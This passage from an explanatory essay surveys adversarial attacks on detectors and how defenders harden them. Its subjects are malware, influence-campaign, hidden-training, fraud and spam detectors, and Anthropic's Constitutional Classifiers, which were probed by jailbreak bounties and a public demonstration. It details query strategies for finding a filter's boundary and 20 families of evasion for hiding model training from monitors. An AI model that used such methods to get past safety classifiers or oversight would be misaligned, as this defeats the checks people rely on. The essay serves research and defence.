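The greedy attack tends to find the same few disguises, while a policy that is still learning tries many combinations. Training on the policy's wider range of disguises protected better against both attacks on average, but results varied widely between detectors. After 15 rounds of training on APG's disguises, the linear support vector machine still let through every app APG disguised. One neural network trained on the learned policy's disguises let through 51.2% of APG's. Random forests did best, letting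 through 1.9% and 3.7% after training on the learned policy's disguises.

Hardening also made the detectors less accurate on unaltered apps. The study measures this with the F-score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall R (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags) as 2PR/(P + R). Hardening lowered the average F-score in the first month after training from 0.804 to 0.748. The random forest's score fell only from 0.833 to 0.818, while the score of a linear detector that limits each feature's weight fell from 0.787 to 0.608. The F-score doesn't show how much of the loss came from flagging more harmless apps.

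McFadden and colleagues don't say outright that they trained new policies for the final test, but their procedure implies it. This matters because in another of their tests, which used policies fixed in advance, only 0.1% of apps got past the hardened detectors. That result alone would make the hardening look almost perfect, though the two tests cover different periods.

The same problem affects their advice on keeping a detector up to date. Adding 400 newly labelled apps a month raised the hardened detectors' average F-score over three years from 0.295 to 0.479, but the fixed policies' success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When each update included another round of hardening, the F-score was 0.490 and the policies' success rate was only 0.6%. This is promising, but no new policy attacked the updated detectors.

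### Changes the defender did not train on

In the experiment with the largest effect, the defender hardened the detectors using only half of the fragments. An attacker with the same half got 8.7% of apps past the detectors. The researchers then gave the attacker the remaining fragments in stages, and with all of them the learned policy got 91.3% of apps through.

The attacker used the same learning method throughout and had full access to the detector from the start, so the new fragments account for the difference. By this point, training on a wider range of disguises gave little protection. Detectors hardened with APG let through 96.1%, less than five percentage points more than detectors trained on the wider range.

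This mismatch is more serious than the one between F1 and F2 in the website experiments, because the attacker doesn't need a new algorithm. The fragments come from ordinary apps, and an attacker can extract more from apps the defender never used. McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders must keep hardening their detectors as attackers' options grow. To do so before an attack, a defender would have to find the new fragments first.

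### Freezing detectors of influence campaigns

An information operation is a campaign in which accounts pose as ordinary users to influence public opinion. Twitter has published archives of accounts that it linked to states and removed. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained detectors and simulated accounts, called agents, on 12 of these campaigns, so the attacker starts from the same malicious examples as the defender. They kept eight more campaigns for testing.

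An agent chooses the emotion of its next post, whether to write something or retweet, and how long to wait. A language model writes the text. The detector reads the posts in order and, after each one, waits for more, flags the account or passes it as harmless. The agent can see whether the detector is still waiting, but not its scores or boundary. An agent trained to evade gains a point if the detector passes it and loses one if the detector flags it. The detector loses twice as much for missing an agent as for a false alarm, and loses a little for waiting.

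The agents have one of three starting points. Some copy the behaviour of real campaign accounts, some also learn to attract more reactions, and some learn to evade a separate, fixed detector. Agents and detectors then take turns training against each other, with different combinations of starting point and goal. Including one agent that never learns, there are ten agents in total. The full method ranks them by how often the resulting detectors miss them, then trains one new detector on them, from easiest to hardest to detect.

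For the re-attack, Tian and Rizoiu froze four detectors and trained new agents against each for 100 iterations, rewarding them only for evasion. The table gives the share of agents that each detector missed, with old agents before the arrow and new ones after it.

| Frozen detector | Agents that started as copies | Agents first trained for reactions | Agents first trained to evade | False-positive rate |
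|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the archived campaigns | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% | 12% |
| Trained in turns against agents first trained to evade | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% | 13% |
| Trained on all ten agents in random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% | 11% |
| Full method, easiest to hardest | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% | 10% |

In the worst case the full method missed 23% of the new agents, compared with 81% for the detector that had never trained against an adaptive agent. The order of training seems to matter as well as the variety of agents, since the last two detectors trained on the same ten agents. But at a false-positive rate of 10%, a detector would flag 100,000 of every million ordinary accounts, far too many for automatic removal.

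The exact rates may also depend on the test data. New agents from two of the three starting points evaded the random-order detector more than half the time on the data used to monitor training, but only 37% and 34% of the time on the final test data. No new agent evaded the full method more than 50% of the time on either set, so the ranking looks more reliable than the 23% figure.

### Why one opponent produces a specialised detector

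The detector in the second row of the table missed 31% of new agents with the same starting point as its training opponents, but 64% of those that started as copies of real accounts. Training against agents skilled at evasion leaves a detector weak against simpler ones, which is surprising at first.

The training opponent determines which malicious examples the detector is trained on. Agents first trained to evade detection learn to wait longer and retweet less, which makes them resemble ordinary users. The detector learns a boundary between those agents and real users. Its training doesn't penalise it for missing malicious accounts that behave differently, including accounts with the habits that made the original campaigns detectable.

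A detector can forget an old strategy once the attacker stops using it. Tian and Rizoiu try to reduce this forgetting by storing earlier versions of both the detector and the attacker and sometimes using them in training. But all the stored versions in one game descend from the same starting point, so they cover only part of what an attacker could do.

Detectors trained against the other kinds of agents also specialised. One trained against copies of real accounts had an F-score of 0.75 on copies that had learned to evade it, but 0.31 on agents first trained to evade. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this test.

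A broader set of opponents also helped against real campaigns. On campaigns by actors absent from the training data, the full method's F-score was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the detector trained only on the archives. When both detectors blocked 10% of ordinary accounts, the full method caught 73% of the accounts linked to Russia's military intelligence agency, while the other detector caught 42%. Those accounts were not adapting to either detector, however.

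The re-attack's agents don't have to influence anyone, so an agent could succeed by behaving like a harmless user and achieving little. In other runs, agents rewarded only for attracting reactions learned to retweet quickly and emotionally, and became easier to catch. Agents rewarded for both evasion and reactions gained 3 to 12 percentage points less in evasion than agents rewarded for evasion alone. Real operators who need an audience might therefore evade detection less well than the re-attack's agents did.

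### Detecting hidden model training

People design the attacks in Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Some proposals for regulating AI would limit large training runs or require developers to report them. To enforce such rules, a regulator or cloud company has to know when someone is training a model on its graphics processors (GPUs). The paper's detector is a random forest that uses nine measurements per second, including power, temperature and memory use, without access to the model or its data.

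The attacker controls the software but can't falsify the measurements. In each of five rounds, the researchers looked for weaknesses in the current detector, designed new ways to disguise model training and retrained the detector on the results. In the last round, the attacker also knew how the detector worked internally. The five rounds produced 20 families of evasion, including changing how heavily the processor works, making training resemble other tasks, mixing it with ordinary use of a model and spreading it across several GPUs.

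Retraining raised detection to 100% for evasion families included in the training data. To test unfamiliar evasions, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. Detection averaged 95.2% across the 18 families designed without knowledge of the detector's internals, although it was only 59.1% for one of them. For the two families designed with that knowledge, the rates were 87.4% and 42.6%.

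An omitted family is only partly new to the detector, because the training data still contain related evasions, some designed by the same people in the same round. A harder test is running the existing detector on the new evasions earlier in each round, before any retraining, which is effectively a re-attack on a frozen detector. The next table compares the two tests, with ranges across the evasions in each round.

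| Round | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining without that family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5, attacker knows the detector's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

By the fourth round, the detector seemed to be getting harder to evade. But once the attacker knew the detector's internals, at least one evasion brought detection back down to 6%. There was no sixth round, so nobody has designed attacks against the final detector.

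Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, because training needs about three times as much computation as ordinary use for the same amount of text. An attacker can spread that computation out but can't avoid it, much as malicious PDFs can't do without their conserved features. However, ordinary use can also be demanding, and by one standard measure of processor use, 101 of 286 workloads other than training fell within the range typical of training. The extra computation may therefore make hidden training slow and expensive without making it easy to recognise. The study doesn't establish how much an attacker with full knowledge would have to slow down.

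### A company's fraud detector

*ProFraudGuard* (Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan, 2026) describes a similar loop for fraudulent business registrations. In each of six cycles, the Amazon researchers trained a language model to write registrations that get low risk scores, then trained the detector to label them as fraud. The language model learned from the detector's scores, with extra rewards for novelty and correct formatting and a penalty for copying legitimate registrations.

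On about 18,000 labelled registrations from a later month, the share of actual fraud among the riskiest 10% rose from 86% to 91%. Training on fraud examples from a language model that received no feedback lowered that share to 83%. Those examples often had formatting errors and lacked variety, so adding poor synthetic attacks can do harm.

The company reports finding 21.51% more fraud than its earlier systems did. Most of this gain came from the new detector before adversarial training began, and the training added only 3.05 percentage points. The results show an improvement on real registrations, but they don't measure resistance to a new attack because Singh and colleagues did not train a new generator against the finished detector.

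### Starting again with the latest data

Suppose an attacker obtains the data used in the last round of retraining, including the attacks the defender generated, and uses it to build a near copy of the finished detector.

The success rates of 9.9% and 16.3% against the hardened Android detectors should stay roughly the same if an attacker steals the training data, because the attackers in those tests already had full access to the detectors. But this applies only to an attacker limited to the same fragments. The stolen data could even help the attacker find better fragments, by showing which combinations of features the defender had already covered. If the attacker then collects new fragments, the 91.3% rate is more relevant.

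The 23% rate in the information-operations study is less reliable. The new agents could observe only whether the detector waited, flagged or passed them, and had only 100 training iterations. An attacker with a good copy of the detector would have neither limit, so the rate would probably rise. Detectors trained only on archives, or against one kind of agent, failed even when attackers had these limits.

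If attackers could access its training data, the hidden-training detector probably wouldn't keep its average of 95.2% on unfamiliar evasions, since knowledge of the previous detector was enough to reduce detection of one evasion to 6%. ProFraudGuard could keep its gain against fraudsters who haven't adapted to it, but there is no evidence of how it would perform against those who have.

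## Spam filters: finding the boundary by asking

Anyone can open a free mailbox, send spam to it and see which messages reach the inbox. This gives a spammer query access to the provider's filter without any of its training data. Lowd and Meek (2005) proved in *Adversarial Learning* that, for simple filters, a spammer can use these results to get a message through with close to the fewest changes possible. In their simulations, this usually took thousands of test messages.

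A defender can therefore protect a filter by making queries less informative, harder to make or easier to notice. In experiments on image classifiers, such defenses worked well against attackers who ignored them, but those who adapted often got through. These defenses probably help least against a spammer who has also collected similar mail and needs only a few queries.

### The cheapest message that gets through

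Lowd and Meek's attacker knows the filter's features and can submit any combination of values. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and an ideal message xᵃ, the spam as the sender would most like to send it. Changing the ideal message makes it less effective, at a cost of

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The task, which Lowd and Meek call adversarial classifier reverse engineering, is to find the accepted message with the lowest cost. The owner of the malicious page in the web-filter example had the same problem, but knew the weights.

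Trying every combination of changes is impractical, since choosing whether to include each of just 30 words already gives more than a billion combinations. Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as learnable only if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the filter's description. The attacker only needs to learn enough of the decision boundary to find the accepted message they most prefer. For some filters, even that takes too many queries. If a filter accepts exactly two messages and the attacker starts with the one they like less, they can find the other only by luck or a nearly exhaustive search.

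### Ten queries to a crossing

Linear filters with continuous features are much easier. Take an invented filter with two features, the number of sales phrases per 100 words (s) and the percentage of letters in capitals (k). It blocks a message if

2s + k > 40

but the attacker doesn't know this. The blocked message has s = 10 and k = 40, and the accepted one has s = 4 and k = 10.

1. The attacker turns the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time. With s lowered to 4, the filter still blocks it, because 8 + 40 = 48. It accepts the message once k falls to 10, so capitals count against a message.
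2. The attacker now has two messages that differ only in k, and tries the midpoint, k = 25. The filter accepts it, so the crossing lies between 25 and 40. The filter blocks the next midpoint, 32.5. Each query halves the remaining segment, and since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024, ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. The crossing is at k = 32, which the attacker now knows to within 0.03.
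3. The attacker steps back one unit, to k = 31, and searches in the same way for the value of s at which the filter blocks the message. The answer is 4.5. Half a unit of s has the same effect as one unit of k, so s has twice the weight.
4. Finally, the attacker compares weights with costs. Suppose the original blocked message is the ideal one, and lowering s by one unit costs 3 while lowering k by one unit costs 1. The message scores 60 and has to lose 20 points. Lowering k to 20 achieves this at a cost of 20, while lowering s to 0 would cost 30.

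Scores and costs are both sums over features, so if features can take any value, the attacker can always minimize the cost by changing only the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost. Each additional feature requires one more search. Lowd and Meek prove that the resulting message costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, and the attacker can make ε as small as they like by making more queries.

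### When the features are words

A word is either present in a message or absent, so the attacker can't close in on the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. Finding out whether a given word ever affects the verdict can also be very hard. The attacker would need a message so close to the boundary that adding or removing that word changes the verdict, and finding one can be as hard as picking numbers from a long list that add up to an exact total. Lowd and Meek prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

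The attack leaves most of the weights unknown. The attacker starts from the accepted message and lists every word in which it differs from the ideal spam. The attacker undoes these changes one at a time, as long as the filter still accepts the result, then tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one. The attacker stops when neither step removes any more changes. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, and the attacker would already have made that swap.

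Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters that they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight from how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, while the maximum-entropy filter fits all the weights together. Both blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer could add or disguise only words from a list.

| Words the spammer could use | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
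|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and none changed over 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the first step because swapping words in the body never changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually start again with a different pair of messages, and say that someone who knows about spam could manage with far fewer queries.

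Neither guarantee applies directly to a neural network that reads text. A linear filter gives a word the same weight in every message, so the attacker has to measure it only once, but a neural network's response to a word depends on the words around it. The network's boundary may cross the line between two messages several times, and halving finds only one crossing, which may require more changes to the spam than another would. Halving also needs a midpoint to test, and there is no text halfway between two texts.

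Attacks on image classifiers handle curved boundaries by estimating the boundary's slope at one point, moving a short distance and estimating again. HopSkipJump, a widely used attack of this kind, has a weaker guarantee. According to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023), it converges to a stationary point, where the slope no longer shows a way to improve, so a disguise that needs much smaller changes may exist elsewhere.

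### A mail collection, a test account, or both

In a "good word" attack, a spammer adds words that are typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compared spammers with and without feedback from the filter. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), they found that adding random or merely common words did not help against naive Bayes, but adding words more frequent in legitimate mail than in spam did, and attacks with feedback were very effective. The news site 150sec reports that spammers needed to add hundreds of words without feedback and fewer than thirty with it.

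Spammers can train a surrogate filter using the public Enron emails as harmless examples and their own spam as harmful ones. They can then rank words by how much they seem to matter before sending anything, but they need feedback from the real filter to learn which disguises work. They can get that feedback by sending each message to a test account, but this takes thousands of queries if they have no idea which words matter.

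A spammer with both a surrogate and an account can design disguises on the surrogate and use the account only to check them. The best evidence for this combination comes from Android malware, where the attackers in McFadden and colleagues' study needed 3.6 submissions on average after practising on a surrogate.

Virus Bulletin also describes a possible defence, in which the filter treats common words as neutral and relies on words from the recipient's vocabulary that an outsider couldn't guess. A public collection or a test account with a different owner would then be of little use against any one person's filter.

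### Scores in the headers

Software from Proofpoint, an email security company, exposed spam scores as well as verdicts because it wrote the scores into message headers, the technical lines that accompany an email. When a customer's mail server returned a message because the recipient didn't exist, the sender could receive those headers. Researchers used such scores to build a copy of the scoring model. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, attackers could learn from such a copy how to write malicious emails that get better scores.

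In the two-feature example, a spammer who could see scores could learn the weight of s by raising s by one and watching the score rise by 2. With only verdicts, learning the weight takes about ten queries.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020) rates the vulnerability's severity as low. (The title swaps two digits of the CVE number.) According to the company, the copied score was an intermediate value that the product didn't use directly to block spam. Most customers also used a newer engine that updates in real time and scores mail separately for each recipient. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to non-existent recipients before it could bounce, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers.

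These are Proofpoint's own claims, and the hardest to judge is that updating its spam rules every five minutes protects the filter. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to defeat a filter today helps a spammer tomorrow. A spammer who sends one test message a second needs almost three hours for 10,000 queries, and Proofpoint would update its rules about 33 times in that period. But if the updates mostly deal with new spam campaigns, the weights of ordinary words may hardly change.

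### The price of a blocked query

A simple limit on queries already slows an attacker down. At 100 messages a day, 10,000 queries would take 100 days, or 100 accounts for one day. But queries also differ in price. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a blocked query can get the attacker's account suspended, while an accepted one costs almost nothing. They write the total as

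cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier blocks, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a blocked one. Existing attacks do badly by this measure. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of them on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries were of the kind that a filter would block.

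Their alternative comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With a single egg, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker can likewise start from the accepted message and move towards the blocked one in small steps until the filter blocks a query. Allowing two blocked queries, like having two eggs, lets the attacker take large steps first and then small ones. The following comparison of the three searches uses the crossing at k = 32 in the invented filter, with the segment divided into 1,024 steps.

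| Search | Total queries | Blocked queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 3 |
| Steps of 32, then single steps | 39 | 2 |
| Single steps | 751 | 1 |

If c₀ is 1, halving has the lowest cost when a blocked query costs less than 29 extra. The two-stage search has the lowest cost between 29 and 712, and single steps do above 712. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that blocked queries cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as accepted ones. Facebook, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but let users put 1,000 photos in an album.

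They also attacked a commercial filter for sexual images. An existing attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were blocked, while the cautious version needed 311, with 79 blocked. If the filter's owner enforced Facebook's rule, the first attack would need 25 accounts and the second would need 12.

Other attacks were harder to make cautious. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's slope by testing random directions around a point on the boundary, and the filter blocks about half of these tests. Replacing them with cautious searches reduced the number of blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but multiplied the total number of queries by at least 350.

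Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, show why this may use up more accounts than it saves. With a limit of 2,400 posts a day and a ban after ten violations, 100 blocked queries use up 10 accounts, but the million accepted queries that go with them use up about 400. Their search divides each segment in the ratio of the accounts used per blocked query and per accepted query. It halves the segment when the two are equal and approaches single steps as blocked queries use up relatively more accounts. They also move the slope tests slightly towards the accepted side. In some settings this improved on earlier attacks by up to 40%.

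Training a surrogate model on the filter's decisions has the same drawbacks, because the attacker has to submit enough harmful examples to learn what the filter blocks.

### Classifiers that notice the questions

A defender can also look for the attacker's probing queries. Blacklight, a system for image classifiers, stores fingerprints of earlier queries from all users and rejects any new query that matches them too closely. The defence built by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues instead returns the second most likely class when a query resembles one it has already judged to be part of an attack, so the attacker can't tell whether the query was detected or simply failed. The group trained both this defence and its attackers by reinforcement learning.

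The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 photographs with up to 5,000 queries. BAGS, one of the two attacks, makes guided random changes and keeps those that help. OARS is an earlier method that uses Blacklight's rejections as feedback to adapt attacks to it.

| Defence | Attacker | Success with BAGS | Success with HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 5% | 100% |
| Blacklight | Standard | 0% | 15% |
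| Blacklight | OARS | 1% | 50% |
| Blacklight | Trained against it | 98% | 78% |
| Misdirection, trained | Standard | 0% | 0% |
| Misdirection, trained and then frozen | Trained against it | 30% | 2% |
| Misdirection, trained on other attacks | OARS | 0% | 50% |
| Misdirection, retrained on OARS | OARS | 0% | 5% |

Blacklight looked strong until an attacker trained against it. Misdirection did better and barely affected accuracy on ordinary images. But OARS with HopSkipJump succeeded 50% of the time until the defence had trained on it. The Android and influence-campaign detectors had the same weakness. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues put the worst-case success rate against their defence at 1–36%, which excludes this 50%. Their set-up also helps the defender, because a single attacker sends half of all queries, and the attack would be much harder to pick out on a real service.

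When the group's only defence was proactive training (training the classifier on generated attacks), HopSkipJump still succeeded every time. The average change it needed after 5,000 queries rose from 0.41 to 0.75, well under the success limit of 3, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.7% to 87.8%. Attacks have since improved. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack whose success rate was more than six percentage points higher than an earlier method's against classifiers trained this way on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection.

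Systems that detect probes can also flag legitimate queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested detection on a mix of attack queries, ordinary photographs and stills from cameras. On ImageNet, Blacklight's standard settings caught 91% of attack queries but had a false-positive rate of 42%, mostly because stills from one camera look alike. Settings that removed the false positives caught only 54% of attack queries. Small alterations that changed the fingerprints also got attack queries past Blacklight.

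Their own detector first collects similar queries, using secret random numbers to make the comparison harder to fool. It then checks whether the classifier's scores for those queries are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the scores tend to drift, while scores for camera stills should not. The detector caught an average of 100% of attack queries, with a false-positive rate of 6% on ImageNet and 0% on CIFAR-10, and the similarity check also held up against OARS. Email could be a harder test than camera stills, since a newsletter goes out in thousands of nearly identical copies.

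Lee and colleagues' detector needs at least 15 similar queries to evaluate a series, about four times as many as the Android attackers used on average. A spammer who had practised on a good surrogate might finish in fewer than 15.

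## Constitutional Classifiers: a boundary that users can query

A company that sells access to a language model is in much the same position as an email provider. Anyone with an account can submit text and see whether it gets through, but the training data stay private. The best-documented case is a series of safety classifiers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A safety classifier screens a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful content. Anthropic built these mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

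Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. In the tests it published in 2026, the attackers found one serious weakness for every 53,000 to 198,000 queries, depending on the version. The newest version takes far less compute to run than the older ones. It also has the best record against attackers, but so few attacks succeeded that its lead could easily be due to chance.

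### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. The chemistry constitution, for example, allows explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are essential for keeping false positives low because they give the classifier harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

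Language models then turn the constitution into training data:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to be useful but not to refuse anything, writes requests covering all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Augmentation multiplies the examples. Models translate and paraphrase them or recast them in the style of known attacks, while the meaning and the label stay the same.
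4. In automated red teaming, the helpful-only model gets descriptions of known attack techniques and writes new attacks based on them. (Red teaming means authorised attempts to defeat a system in order to find its weaknesses.)
5. The team adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text, to limit false positives further.

The third and fourth steps are a form of proactive training, much broader than in the website study, where the defender prepared for a single method of disguise. Breadth seems to help here too. At a fixed false-positive rate, classifiers caught more attacks when Sharma and colleagues gave them more training data or more kinds of augmentation. But the generated attacks start from known techniques, so they probably cover variations on those techniques better than new ideas.

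### Scoring an unfinished answer

The first system had two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned for this task. The input classifier checked the prompt. The output classifier checked the answer as the model wrote it, because users expect text to appear immediately and a company can't take back what they have already read.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates after four tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.91. The fourth estimate passes the threshold, so the user sees only the first three tokens.

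The training examples have only one label each, for the whole answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore compare the estimate at every position with that label:

loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, pₖ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₖ is the estimate after k tokens. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log pₖ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The first term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and acts as regularisation.

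There are two natural choices for pₖ. One is the raw score sₖ at that position. The other is the highest score so far, which matches how the system works in use, since an answer that has been cut off stays cut off. But with the second choice only the highest-scoring position affects training, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues move gradually from one to the other:

pₖ = (1 − ω) · sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)

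The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The rule makes false positives hard to avoid in long answers, because a single high score anywhere stops the text.

### What an outsider can reconstruct

Sharma and colleagues publish their constitutions in full and describe the method, but withhold some details for security. The training set and the models are private. An outsider could generate data from roughly the same distribution by having another language model write examples for each published category. They would have to guess the mixture of augmentations and generated attacks, and they couldn't start from the Claude model that Anthropic used.

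It is hard to say how good this surrogate would be. Alecci and colleagues' attacks on photographs mostly failed when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's. If that carries over to text, the constitution would help an attacker less than the public blacklists helped the owner of a malicious website.

Hiding the constitution wouldn't protect much either. Carlini and colleagues say a legitimate secret should be replaceable and hard to extract. Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and generate new data, but anyone can learn roughly which subjects it forbids by asking about them.

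### A bounty without a winner, and a demonstration with one

In their main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that defeats a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. To win, they had to get the prototype to answer all ten questions they were given, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A language model graded the answers against lists of expected details.

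None of the 113 reports met this standard, although nine got more than six questions answered. When an answer had to match the unprotected model's level of detail, the best participant got six questions answered across all their reports. The published figure of over 3,000 hours of effort is cautious, since the central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

One report at first appeared to succeed, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifier, which is fair for comparing classifiers, but an attacker could benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

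The bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Its robustness came partly from a threshold too strict for practical use.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version on chemical weapons, with smaller models, many more permitted categories and new thresholds. It refused over 95% of a set of attacks, compared with 14% for the same Claude model without classifiers. The set included 5,681 attacks that used transformations absent from the augmentation, and some aimed specifically at classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Computation rose by 23.7%.

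The 95% was still measured against attacks that the team had prepared in advance, and nobody could see the new classifier's verdicts and try again. A public demonstration in February 2025 was closer to the re-attacks on frozen malware and influence-campaign detectors, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with the system, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

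Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The two tests involved roughly similar amounts of work, so the difference in outcome may partly reflect the prototype's very high refusal rate. But the questions and the feedback also differed. Participants in the demonstration could get an answer graded immediately, while those in the bounty programme mostly had one retry after learning which answers had passed.

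### Whether "universal" is the right test

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty required a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues chose the criterion with a non-expert in mind who wants to carry out a long technical process. Such an attacker needs help at nearly every step and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In their illustrative model of an N-step process, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate the best participant achieved, and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

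The paper calls this model illustrative, and it assumes the steps are independent. But an attack that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones, and the attacker can keep trying at the steps where it failed. The model also doesn't describe a trained chemist who lacks only one or two steps. For that person, the success rate on single questions matters more, and it varied widely. Only four reports included a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 included one to the easiest. Willison's objection therefore holds for some attackers, but it doesn't undermine the result for the amateurs Anthropic was most worried about.

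### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing showed that the first design had a weakness because it judged prompts and answers separately, while some exchanges are recognisably harmful only when the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt together with the answer generated so far. Their version used 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model had to check every answer.

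A lighter first-stage classifier reduces computation by checking all traffic and passing only about 10% of it to the second stage, which makes the decision. If the second stage uses one unit of computation per exchange, the first uses about a third of a unit. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore uses about 33 units and the second uses 10, so the first accounts for about 77% of the total. As with the website filter in front of a honeypot, the first stage can tolerate many false alarms, but anything it misses never reaches the second.

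The final version gets most of its first stage for free. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations in each of its layers. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ contains the activations at token t, and W and b are learned weights. This is the same kind of formula as in the invented web-page filter at the start, but with activations as the features. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

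Training the probe raises a problem that also affected the output classifier. A harmful answer often starts with a few harmless sentences, and a harmless answer may start with the same ones. If the loss counts every position equally, training pushes the score for those sentences towards the middle, although there is nothing harmful in them. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't stop an answer. They then weight the loss at each position by

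wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Take a harmful answer with just two positions, scoring −3 and 3, and set τ to 1. The first gets a weight of about 0.2% and the second about 99.8%, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. In a harmless answer, the same formula gives most weight to the position that looks most harmful. Training therefore concentrates on the false alarms most likely to interrupt a legitimate user.

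If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system decides on a combination of the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

This kind of combination did better on recorded attacks than either part alone. Its parts make different mistakes more often than two separate classifiers do.

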